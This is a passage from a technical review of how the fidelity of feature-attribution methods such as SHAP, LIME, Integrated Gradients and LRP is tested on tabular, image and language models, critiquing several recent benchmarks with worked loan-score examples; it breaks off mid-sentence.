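In the interaction test, a flag changes the weight of a continuous feature. Suppose income has a weight of 1 for young applicants and 3 for old ones. For an old applicant with an income of 1, the output rises from 0 to 3 relative to a baseline of zero for both features. The test's formula attributes all 3 points to income and none to the age flag. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If income is added first, it contributes 1 and the flag contributes 2, and if the flag is added first, it contributes nothing and income contributes 3. The averages are 2 for income and 1 for the flag, so even exact Shapley values would fail the test.

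In the cancellation test, a flag can cancel the effect of a continuous feature. Lee and colleagues compare this to a patient whose normal temperature means little because they have just taken a fever-reducing drug. If the feature would have added 1 and the flag cancels it, the test's formula gives +1 to the feature and −1 to the flag, while Shapley values give +0.5 and −0.5. Gradient methods give both features zero on the hand-set network, because small changes in the cancelled feature no longer affect the output.

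The formula for the interaction test adds the flag first, while the one for the cancellation test adds the continuous feature first. If the cancellation test had used the other order, both true scores would be zero and the gradient methods would have been perfect. Either order is a legitimate way to count contributions, so neither test can show that gradient methods or Shapley values handle interactions wrongly. A user who wants to know about cancelled effects still has reason to avoid gradient methods, which can miss such effects completely.

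KernelSHAP's results are stronger evidence of a real error. It estimates the same Shapley values as Shapley sampling, but its error was over eight times as large on the hand-set cancellation test and 35 times as large on the logical AND. The underlying problem is that KernelSHAP samples too few coalitions for features that interact, though Lee and colleagues blame its linear fit.

The meaningful-zeros test is for features whose value of 0 carries information, such as a heart rate of zero. But its formula uses zero as the baseline, so a feature at zero has a true score of zero by definition. Gradient×Input also gives such features zero, so its large error must come from features with a value of 1, where the slope at the input does not reflect a jump in the output between 0 and 1. Integrated Gradients had no error because it uses the slopes along the whole line from the baseline to the input.

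The methods differed much less on trained networks. Integrated Gradients no longer scored perfectly on interactions and did slightly worse than Shapley sampling. On cancellations it improved from 0.175 to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so the gradient does not vanish entirely. The trained networks also made prediction errors, which again makes it hard to separate the method's mistakes from the network's.

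These errors measure the size of the scores, not their order. In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, Kara compared six ways of handling data in which one class is rare, such as loan defaults, and ranked them by how well they preserved SHAP attributions. Two measures of rank agreement, Spearman and Kendall correlation, put 14 of the 15 pairs of treatments in the same order. Spearman correlation and the total absolute error agreed on only 8 of the 15, about what one would expect by chance. A method with a small error in Lee and colleagues' tests may therefore still rank the features badly.

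## How is fidelity tested when the model's ranking is unknown?

A lender's production model, unlike white-box models and constructed tasks, usually has no known feature ranking to compare against. Testers instead change the features that an attribution method ranks highest and record how far the model's output moves. If the method's ranking is right, changing the top features should move the output more than changing the bottom ones.

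The way the tester changes a feature mostly determines whether such a test rewards sensitivity or contribution. Replacing an applicant's income with the average, adding a little noise to the applicant's actual income, and training a new model without the income column are three different experiments.

### The main tests

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write eight common tests in a shared notation. In simplified form, with f(x) for the model's output and φᵢ for the score of feature i, they are:

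- Deletion: replace the top-ranked feature with a baseline value, then the top two, and so on. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. (The paper uses the equivalent area over the curve, known as AOPC, where larger is better.)
- Insertion: start from the baseline and restore the features in ranked order. A larger area is better.
- Comprehensiveness: f(x) − f(x with the top k features replaced). Larger is better.
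- Sufficiency: f(x) − f(x with everything except the top k replaced). Smaller is better.
- Faithfulness correlation: replace random sets of features with baseline values, and correlate the drop in output with the sum of each set's scores.
- Infidelity: the average of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² over random changes I to the input. Smaller is better.
- Prediction gap on important features (PGI): the average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ is the input with a little random noise on the top k features. Larger is better.
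- Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU): the same, with the noise on all the other features. Smaller is better.

For the loan score 3a + 2b + c, the table shows whether ranking the features by weight or by contribution scores better on each test. The weights of a, b and c are 3, 2 and 1, and the applicant's contributions relative to the average applicant are 0.3, 2 and 3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The figures for deletion, insertion, PGI and PGU are averages over k = 1, 2 and 3. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use k = 1, and faithfulness correlation replaces one feature at a time.

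| Test | Better | Weights as scores | Contributions as scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | Low | 2.67 | 0.87 |
| Insertion | High | 2.63 | 4.43 |
| Comprehensiveness | High | 0.3 | 3 |
| Sufficiency | Low | 5 | 2.3 |
| Faithfulness correlation | High | −0.99 | 1 |
| Infidelity | Low | 0 | 0.113 |
| PGI | High | 0.275 | 0.186 |
| PGU | Low | 0.086 | 0.176 |

The first five tests prefer contributions and the last three prefer weights, although both sets of scores are exactly right. Replacing a feature in a linear model removes its contribution, so a test that replaces features rewards a ranking by contribution. Noise has a different effect. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average change in output is

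σ × √(2/π) × √(sum of the squared weights of the noisy features).

This expression doesn't include the applicant's own values, so ranking features by the size of their weights always gives the best possible PGI. The same is true of a logistic regression's probability, because the probability always rises with the log-odds.

Infidelity multiplies each score by the change in the feature, so it treats the scores as slopes. Applying it to contributions requires first dividing each one by the feature's distance from the baseline. Infidelity also depends on the sizes of the scores, not just their order. For the loan applicant, doubling every weight would give an infidelity of 0.14, worse than that of the contributions, without changing the ranking.

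The tests also treat signs differently. Measured from applicants near the pass mark, the contributions were −1.2 for income, 0 for savings and 3 for years at address. Ranking by absolute size puts income second, but replacing income raises the loan score from 2.3 to 3.5, and in a deletion test the score should fall. The signed order puts income last, so it gets a better deletion score. Ranking by absolute size does better on PGI, which ignores the direction of the change.

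### OpenXAI's results with small noise

Agarwal and colleagues ran PGI and PGU on the same models whose weights they had compared with attributions. They made 100 noisy copies of each input, adding noise with σ = 0.1 to features scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives some of the PGI results.

| Method | HELOC, logistic regression | HELOC, network | Adult Income, network | German Credit, network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
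| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.230 | 0.056 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.230 | 0.056 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.063 |
| Random ranking | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.069 | 0.030 |

On the HELOC logistic regression, SHAP's PGI score was only about a sixth of the way from the random ranking's score to the gradient's. SHAP was also close to random on PGU, with 0.096 against 0.098 for random scores and 0.073 for the gradient. For a logistic regression, PGI indirectly compares an attribution with the model's weights, so these results don't independently confirm SHAP's poor correlation with the weights.

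The tests on neural networks are more informative because the slope at one point doesn't always predict the effect of noise. On most of the datasets, it did. On Adult Income, SHAP did no better than random scores, so these SHAP scores don't help identify which small changes would move this network's output.

German Credit is the exception. Its 20 features become 60 columns after one-hot encoding, and adding a little noise to a yes-or-no column makes no sense, so the benchmark flips such columns with a probability of about 8%. A flip changes a column by its full range, and switching off the category that applies removes its contribution. That may be why the two methods that measure contributions did best on this dataset. One would expect the same result on the other datasets if continuous features were replaced with a baseline, but the benchmark has no such test.

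### Metamorphic testing

Software testers use metamorphic testing when they don't know what a program's correct output is. They run the program on related inputs and check that the outputs are related in the expected way. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) apply this idea to feature scores in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality, and kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best model's. This left 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine, which they explained with SHAP and LIME.

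One test checks whether features with larger scores move the prediction more. It shifts each standardised feature by the same amount and correlates the sizes of the resulting changes in the prediction with the sizes of the scores. On the house price data, the average Spearman correlation was 0.626 for SHAP and 0.711 for LIME. On the wine data, it was 0.290 for SHAP and 0.313 for LIME. For random scores, the correlation was about zero on both datasets.

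In a linear model, equal shifts change the output in proportion to the weights, so this test also favours slopes over contributions. A similar problem affects the rule that shifting a feature with a score near zero should barely change the prediction or the explanation. Between 26% and 33% of the features with such scores failed this test, but a feature can fail it even when its score is an accurate contribution. For example, an applicant with exactly average income has an income contribution of zero, yet shifting income changes the loan score more than shifting any other feature.

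Spieker and colleagues also check whether the output changes for the top two features are in the same ratio as their scores. The check failed for 33% to 70% of inputs, so the sizes of the scores are less reliable than their order, at least as a guide to sensitivity.

Their other two relations compare pairs of models. When two models have the same top feature, shifting it should move both predictions in the same direction, and it nearly always did for houses (98–99%) and usually for wine (86%). When the top features differ, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature. SHAP gave different top features for 10–12% of the pairs, and the expected response was missing in 66–76% of those cases. Spieker and colleagues suggest that such differences often come from the explainer and not the models. That could be right, but this test alone can't establish it, because two models can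 have different top contributions without the expected difference in sensitivity.

### Unfamiliar inputs and replacement values

Adding small noise keeps an input close to a real one, but replacing features can create unlikely combinations of values, as filling them in independently does in SHAP. If the output then drops, the cause may be the loss of an important feature or the unusual combination itself. This ambiguity can be a problem for a neural network but not for a linear model, which applies the same weights to every input.

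The replacement value also matters because it sets the test's baseline. The loan applicant's feature contributions are measured relative to the average applicant. Their faithfulness correlation is perfect when the tester replaces features with average values, but falls to 0.92 when the tester uses values from applicants near the pass mark. The correlation falls because the test's baseline changed, even though the contributions are as correct as before. A fair test of a method that uses a baseline therefore has to replace features with that baseline.

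In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) choose replacement values by experiment. They replace a random 10%, 25%, 40% and 80% of the features with each candidate value and pick the one that reduces the model's accuracy least. They reason that every candidate removes the same information, so a larger loss of accuracy probably reflects unfamiliar inputs. The rule is sensible, but a value can also disturb the model less because it resembles ordinary data and gives the model a misleading cue, such as a plausible but wrong income.

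### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to deal with unfamiliar inputs. The tester replaces the top-ranked features with an uninformative value throughout the training and test data, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has trained on similar data, the test inputs are no longer unfamiliar. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

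However, the new model can use information that the original model did not use, so ROAR measures how much information remains in the data. Suppose income and savings are identical for all of a lender's applicants, once standardised. If income is removed, a new model can put a weight of 5 on savings and give the same scores as before, but removing years at address loses information that no other feature holds. ROAR would therefore give a higher score to a ranking with years at address first, although that feature has the smallest weight in the original model and, on average, the smallest contribution.

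Katakam used ROAR on two real datasets. He averaged each method's absolute scores into a global ranking, replaced the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of features with their means, and trained new networks. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve from 0 to 50% removal, where lower is better.

| Method | Adult Income | Credit card default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
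| Gradient×Input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

All five methods score within 0.01 of each other on both datasets, and the two best on Adult Income are the two worst on credit card default. Katakam concludes that the methods identify comparably important features. That may be true, but he didn't include a random ranking for comparison, so the results could also mean that the test hardly responds to the ranking.

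There are good reasons to suspect the latter. Doubling the areas gives an average accuracy of 79–80% on Adult Income, compared with 81.5% before any removal. About three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a network with no useful features could reach about 75% by always predicting the lower income. The network trained on the credit data had even less accuracy to lose, whichever ranking set the order of removal. About 78% of those customers did not default, so always predicting "no default" would beat the network's original accuracy of 77.4%.

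On images, Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better under ROAR than random rankings. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace much of this to negative attributions. ROAR removes the features with the highest signed attributions, so features with large negative attributions stay in the data, and these are often informative. Suppose a patch showing wings adds 1 to an image model's score for "kite" but 2 to its scores for all the other birds. The patch raises the score for "kite" but lowers its probability, so its attribution for that probability is negative. After ROAR has removed the stronger evidence, a new model can still learn to recognise kites from the wings. Its accuracy stays high, which ROAR counts against the attribution method.

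Ranking by absolute size, as Katakam had already done, solves this problem. But when a feature is removed, a redundant one can still supply the same information. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest, so that a better ranking gives higher accuracy. If income and savings are identical, keeping only income then gives higher accuracy than keeping only years at address, as it should. Redundancy is a problem again when the tester keeps two features, because income and savings together hold no more information than either alone.

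To save time, they also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which continues training the original model on the altered data. In the fastest version, they adjust only the final layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, which makes it about 100 times faster. Freezing the other layers also keeps the test closer to the model whose ranking is in question.

One study compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets. Under ROAR, all three did worse than a random ranking when 90% of the features were removed. When the top features were kept instead, Integrated Gradients came first every time. The study also measured the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and removing the top features. On this combined measure, Integrated Gradients scored 72.5, 20.0 and 21.7 on the three datasets, while SmoothGrad scored 39.5, 5.2 and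 0.9.

Cai and colleagues take this order as support for their tests, since they expected Integrated Gradients to win on theoretical grounds. But the tests replace pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, while the other two methods measure sensitivity and have no baseline. Its win may therefore be due more to the design of the tests than to its fidelity. On a larger image model, Integrated Gradients scored only 3.3 and SmoothGrad 14.4. This result should count against the test if the earlier win counts as support, but Cai and colleagues looked for faults in Integrated Gradients instead.

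### Scores that barely respond to the ranking

An audit from August 2026 gives a clearer case of a test that can't separate rankings. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, explained models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features and 253 records. They replaced the top k features with their averages and computed

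fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k replaced)| / |f(x)|.

For XGBoost, a model that adds up many small decision trees, the fidelity of SHAP was 0.620 whether Ralinirina and colleagues replaced 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features. LIME's was between 0.620 and 0.622. They attribute this to the model's extreme confidence, which they think makes the prediction change by about the same fraction whichever features they replace.

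The flat curve could also mean that both methods succeeded. If three features determine almost the whole prediction and both methods find them, replacing more features would change almost nothing further. Replacing three random features, or the three lowest-ranked, would have distinguished the two explanations, but the audit includes neither test. The comparison at 82 features is uninformative for any model because both rankings replace all but one of the same 83 features, so the two sets of replaced features are nearly identical.

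A more basic problem is that the formula gives a fidelity of 1 when replacing the top features doesn't change the prediction at all, whereas Ralinirina and colleagues say that a value near 1 means the prediction shifts noticeably. On their neural network, fidelity was 0.984 for LIME's top three features and 0.839 for SHAP's. They treat LIME's result as evidence that its top features are important, but by the formula, replacing those features changed the prediction by only 1.6%, compared with 16.1% for SHAP's. They then average fidelity with a stability measure to get a "Trust Score", in which LIME beats SHAP on this network by 0.812 to 0.729. A lender who chose a method by this score would be rewarding it for finding features that hardly affect the prediction.

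### How far the tests agree

The largest recent comparison is DocXEval, from October 2026. It applies 13 attribution methods and 17 evaluation measures to four models that read documents such as forms and receipts, on eight datasets. Saifullah and colleagues rank the methods under each measure and report moderate to strong agreement among several measures of fidelity, including deletion curves, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation. For faithfulness correlation, replacing 20%, 40% or 60% of the features made little difference.

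Saifullah and colleagues found that two tests, monotonicity and infidelity, couldn't separate the methods. A ranking passes the monotonicity test only if the model's output moves steadily in one direction as the tester changes features in ranked order. Almost every ranking failed, because even a tiny reversal in the output counts as a failure. Infidelity, which they ran with random noise, gave almost identical scores to all the methods except the two that read a model's attention weights. They consider both tests unsuitable for this setting.

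The tests that agreed all replace features with a baseline, so on a linear model they would all favor methods that measure contributions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be. Occlusion's overall win is also weaker evidence, because occlusion works much like the tests and uses the same baselines. Infidelity with noise is the only test in the group that would favor methods that measure sensitivity, but its results were too uniform to show whether a different method would have won.

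Even tests that replace features with the same baseline can give conflicting results when features interact. In a linear model, the same features always score best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because one test removes the contributions that the other keeps. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features in which different features score best on the two tests. Its output is 20 with all four present, and removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The output is 1 with only features 1 and 2 present, 7 with only features 2 and 3, and 6 with only features 3 and 4. The table compares three explanations of the model's output with all four features present.

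| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test gives its best score to a different explanation. The infidelity test here removes one feature at a time, so it favors scores that match the four individual drops in output. Sufficiency favors the pair of features that best supports the output without the others, and comprehensiveness favors the pair whose removal lowers the output most. The model isn't unusual either, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

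Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because researchers share a general idea of fidelity that leaves important details open, rather than because they have rival ideas of it or measure the same quantity with different errors. An explanation can only be accurate relative to a definite claim, and a list of scores doesn't specify one. The scores could be meant to predict small changes, to identify the features that the output depends on, or to identify those that would be enough to produce it. The tester has to choose the claim, the inputs to compare and the way to combine the results.

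This seems right, and the loan score supports it with a simpler model, where measurement error plays no part. But some tests are still better than others. Even after the tester has chosen a claim to test, a test can be wrong for that claim, have its formula backwards, or fail to distinguish good rankings from random ones.

Shanklin and colleagues' main example is a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in credit denial notices. It groups features into factors, computes each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved reference applicant, and names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing the notice with the best score on a version of faithfulness correlation. They see good reason to use a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, since a denied applicant wants to know what separated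 them from approval. The procedure allows this, but the Wells Fargo researchers illustrate it with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

They find no such clear grounds for the way Shapley values treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

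Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss the same reasons that occlusion misses. If a model applied a penalty when either of two factors was bad, correcting only one would leave the penalty in place for an applicant with both problems, so neither factor would count as a reason.

### Optimising the score directly

One approach is to search directly for the ranking with the best deletion or insertion score, although a good score may not be all that fidelity requires. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this with a method called Ra-NEM, which leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a second network to score every pixel. Each training step keeps roughly the k highest-scoring pixels, for a randomly chosen k, and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise. The second network learns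 to choose pixels that keep the classifier confident in its original prediction. After training, it can score the pixels of a new image in a few milliseconds.

Møller and colleagues measure fidelity as the insertion area minus the deletion area. Averaged over four image classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, Integrated Gradients 0.374 and the plain gradient 0.294. But Ra-NEM came fifth on one classifier, 0.139 behind the best method, perhaps because it predicts a ranking from its training instead of searching for the best one for each image.

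For a linear model, the best ranking under either curve is the exact order by signed contribution, so a high score would be strong evidence of fidelity to contributions. With interactions, the best score can require ranking two factors with identical roles in the model first and last. Credit use and credit history are two such factors in the credit example, where the four factors together raise the log-odds by 9.5. Deleting credit use first, then delinquency and inquiries, lowers this total fastest, to 5.5, 2.5 and 0. Credit history comes last, when there is nothing left to remove from the total.

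The best insertion order starts with delinquency and inquiries and puts the interacting pair at the end. This is the order of the Shapley values, and it also gives the largest difference when the deletion area is subtracted from the insertion area. Combining the curves therefore helps in this case, provided the tester deletes the top features first. The deletion formula that Møller and colleagues print removes the lowest-ranked features first, and the two areas then contain the same information if both tests use the same replacement value.

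The size of Ra-NEM's advantage also depends on the replacement value. On one classifier, the order of the methods stayed the same, but Ra-NEM beat a method based on random masks by 0.466 to 0.267 with zeros as the replacement and by only 0.261 to 0.198 with blurring.

Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang (2024), who warn that maximising such scores can produce sequences of changes that move the output efficiently without describing how the model normally works. Møller and colleagues guard against this in part by using several replacement values and checking whether the ranking changes when they scramble the classifier's weights. The average Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is only 0.051, so Ra-NEM isn't simply outlining the main object in each picture. But a ranking can depend on the model and still rely on its odd behaviour on half-blank images. A high score establishes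 that the chosen pixels control the output under these replacements, but a user who wants to know about small changes to a real image would need a test that makes small changes.

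## Do the findings hold for image and language models?

For image and language models, results still depend heavily on the choice of test, and the order of the methods also changes from one network to another. Most of the tabular models in the tests so far had fewer than a hundred inputs, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 numbers. A language model's prompt can have thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

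### What changes with size

Exact Shapley values take too much computation with this many features, so programs for images group pixels into superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on three image classifiers, LIME and KernelSHAP score about 80 superpixels per image. Even 80 superpixels have about 10²⁴ coalitions (subsets), of which KernelSHAP samples 2,208. All the pixels in a superpixel share one score, so these rankings are much coarser than a gradient's.

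Gradients still take little compute, but they are noisy. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations change when the image changes slightly. The plain gradient's instability was 0.770 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network that combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer, and 2.692 on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. SmoothGrad's instability was lower, at 0.242 on ResNet-50 and 0.699 on ViT-B/16.

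Tokens raise a different problem, because a language model turns each one into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers, and a gradient method computes a slope for each number. The user then has to combine the slopes into one score per token. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared slopes gives an unsigned sensitivity, while multiplying each slope by its embedding number and adding the products gives Gradient×Input, a contribution. If a token's embedding is (2, 2) and its slopes are (1, −1), the sensitivity is 1.4 and the contribution is 0. Sensitivity is also harder to interpret for words than for income, because a small step away from one word's embedding usually doesn't reach another word's.

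Removing a token or a patch creates an unnatural input, such as a sentence with a hole in it or a photograph with a grey square. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the hole by averaging over possible replacements. Their score for a token is

log [ P(response | prompt) / Σₜ P(t | rest of the prompt) × P(response | prompt with t in its place) ],

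where t runs over the whole vocabulary. This is occlusion with conditional filling, but it needs no separate model of how the features are related, because the language model itself supplies the probabilities of the replacements.

The method can still underrate tokens that the model uses, because the score describes how much information a token adds to the rest of the prompt. If the rest of the prompt makes a token nearly certain, the sum has only one large term, which equals the numerator, so the score is close to zero. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "Tower" could score almost nothing even if the model relied on it heavily.

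### Image classifiers

*Playing the Network Backward* tests fidelity by pixel flipping, a deletion test that changes pixels in ranked order. The table gives the area under the output curve over the first 20% of flips, averaged over 565 images. Lower is better, and the figures are comparable only within a column. VGG-16 is another convolutional network.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
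| Gradient | 8.08 | 10.96 | 5.91 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 9.24 | 5.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.93 | 11.89 | 5.82 |
| LIME | 7.68 | 12.62 | 5.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 7.50 | 12.82 | 5.81 |
| Best LRP variant | 6.12 | 7.89 | 4.43 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backward through the network, dividing it at each unit in proportion to what the unit's inputs contributed. Variants of LRP led on all three networks. They had a tuning advantage, because the researchers chose among 7 to 30 settings for each variant on separate images, while the gradient, LIME and KernelSHAP each ran with one setting. But tuning for this test can't explain the whole lead, because some LRP variant still beat the other five methods on every network when the researchers chose its settings for a different goal.

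SmoothGrad came first among the other five on every network. The linear examples would suggest a different result, because deletion tests there favor methods that measure contribution, and SmoothGrad measures sensitivity. Cai and colleagues also found SmoothGrad ahead of Integrated Gradients on their larger image model. In deep image networks, the noise in the slopes may matter more than whether a method measures sensitivity or contribution. Integrated Gradients may also have done worse here because its baseline was a black image.

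The order of the methods below SmoothGrad differed between networks. KernelSHAP and LIME ranked above Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient on the vision transformer but below them on VGG-16. The Spearman correlation between the rankings of all five methods on these two networks is exactly 0. On ResNet-50, the four methods other than SmoothGrad scored so closely that their order means little.

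The size of the pieces that a test removes also seems to matter. LIME and KernelSHAP beat both Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient on all three networks in selectivity, a deletion test that removes whole patches. This test probably suits methods that score superpixels, because superpixels resemble patches, while flipping scattered pixels suits methods that score every pixel. A test meant to show which regions matter should therefore remove whole regions.

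Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight networks, one convolutional and seven based on transformers, using 1,000 images. They report that the ranking of the methods carries over only weakly from one network to another, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.35. That figure comes from the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. It measures localisation rather than fidelity, because a classifier may rely on the background. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP had the highest pointing-game score on the vision transformer, 0.961, but performed much worse than LRP on pixel flipping, a test of fidelity.

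The benchmark's statistics also show how far the order carries over on fidelity. The researchers used Friedman's test, whose statistic χ² converts directly into the average Spearman correlation between networks:

average ρ = (χ²/(k − 1) − 1) / (N − 1), for k methods and N networks.

With 11 methods and 8 networks, the pointing game's χ² of 34.6 gives the reported average rank correlation of 0.35 between networks. The two fidelity tests have χ² values of 22.9 and 8.6, which give correlations of only 0.18 and −0.02. Someone who picked the most faithful method on one of these networks would therefore have learned very little about which method is most faithful on another.

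The value of −0.02 comes from faithfulness correlation, which did not distinguish between the methods (p = 0.57), probably because of the test's design. Nishankar and colleagues changed only 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, and only 20 times per image. The resulting correlations varied by 0.22 to 0.25 between images, about as much as correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers vary by chance (0.23). They also converted all attribution scores to absolute values, so evidence against the predicted class counted as evidence for it. In DocXEval, which replaced at least 20% of the features at a time, the same test agreed with other deletion tests. The near-zero results are therefore weak evidence against the attribution methods.

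The other fidelity test changes 448 pixels at a time in ranked order and correlates the pixels' attribution scores with the changes in the model's output. The plain gradient came first on four of the eight networks. RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the model's output, came first on three. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's last feature maps by their gradients, came first on ResNet-50, the only convolutional network. LIME's correlation was negative on four of the seven transformers. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient did better than SmoothGrad in this test but clearly worse in pixel flipping, so two fidelity tests can give opposite results even on the same network architecture.

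### Words and tokens

Comparisons on text are less conclusive. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, using a dataset of 2,000 movie reviews. DeepLIFT had the best fidelity scores overall, and SHAP's attributions best matched the phrases people marked as reasons for the rating.

DeepLIFT's lead was clearest on "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. These randomly drop parts of each token's embedding, with probabilities that depend on the token's score, rather than deleting whole tokens, which Dhaini and colleagues consider inaccurate. But *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with larger average scores keeps more of the input, which can improve its result without making it more faithful.

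Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rankings are identical, but if the scores are the probabilities of keeping each token, the first method keeps 80% of the input on average and the second keeps 20%, so the first will usually do better on soft sufficiency. The same paper proposes comparing all methods at the same average probability of keeping a token. Without that control, DeepLIFT's lead could partly reflect the size of its scores.

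*DMDIntel* (2026) masks the highest-scoring tokens and measures the loss of accuracy. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, masking the tokens that Integrated Gradients scored highest, a narrow set of explicit terms, greatly reduced accuracy. *DMDIntel* treats this narrow focus as a weakness because Integrated Gradients misses words that matter in context. But if the classifier depends mainly on a few slurs, a faithful ranking should put them first. The narrow focus may then be a fault of the classifier, and an explanation that spread the credit more widely would hide it.

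Some studies offer little evidence on whether gradient methods or SHAP have higher fidelity. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, prefers Integrated Gradients to KernelSHAP on DistilBERT, a small transformer, because Integrated Gradients gave steadier scores and highlighted words such as "wonderful". Kancharla judged this by inspection and didn't measure fidelity, so the result mostly concerns plausibility. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) measures fidelity on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it compares gradient methods with attention-based ones and lists neither SHAP nor LIME.

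### Features inside a language model

Attribution methods can also rank a model's internal features, such as those found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to express a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use these features because each tends to respond to a single recognisable theme, whereas a neuron often responds to several.

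Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution scores for such features with the effects of changing them. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained two probes, which are small models that predict from the features whether a movie review is positive. One was a logistic regression with 76% accuracy, and the other was a small neural network with 74%.
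2. They explained the probes' outputs with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, and averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. All three methods measured contributions from the same 100 background sentences.
3. They steered 116 features one at a time. Steering means adding a fixed amount to a feature's activity, here at the last token, and letting GPT-2 continue from there. The amount was larger for features with higher typical activity.
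4. They recorded how far each change moved GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

The table gives the Spearman correlations between the scores and the effects, ignoring the signs of both for "importance" and keeping them for "direction". Asterisks mark results that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
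| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Network | Gradient×Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Network | Size of the first-layer weights | −0.011 | No sign |

The three attribution methods share a row for the linear probe because they are the same calculation. The probe's slope is constant and the baseline is the average of the background sentences, so all three methods multiply a feature's weight by its distance from that average. Xie and Al-Moubayed present the perfect agreement as a check on their code. It also means that their four significant results out of eight for the linear probe include one result counted three times.

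These linear scores are exact, so their low correlations with the steering effects can't come from errors in SHAP. One cause is that the probe learns which features predict the label of a review, while GPT-2 may use others to choose its next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this test because they wanted explanations to describe the language model. The test suits somebody who plans to steer GPT-2, but a perfect explanation of the probe can fail it.

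The averaging is a more serious problem for the results on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average signed score is

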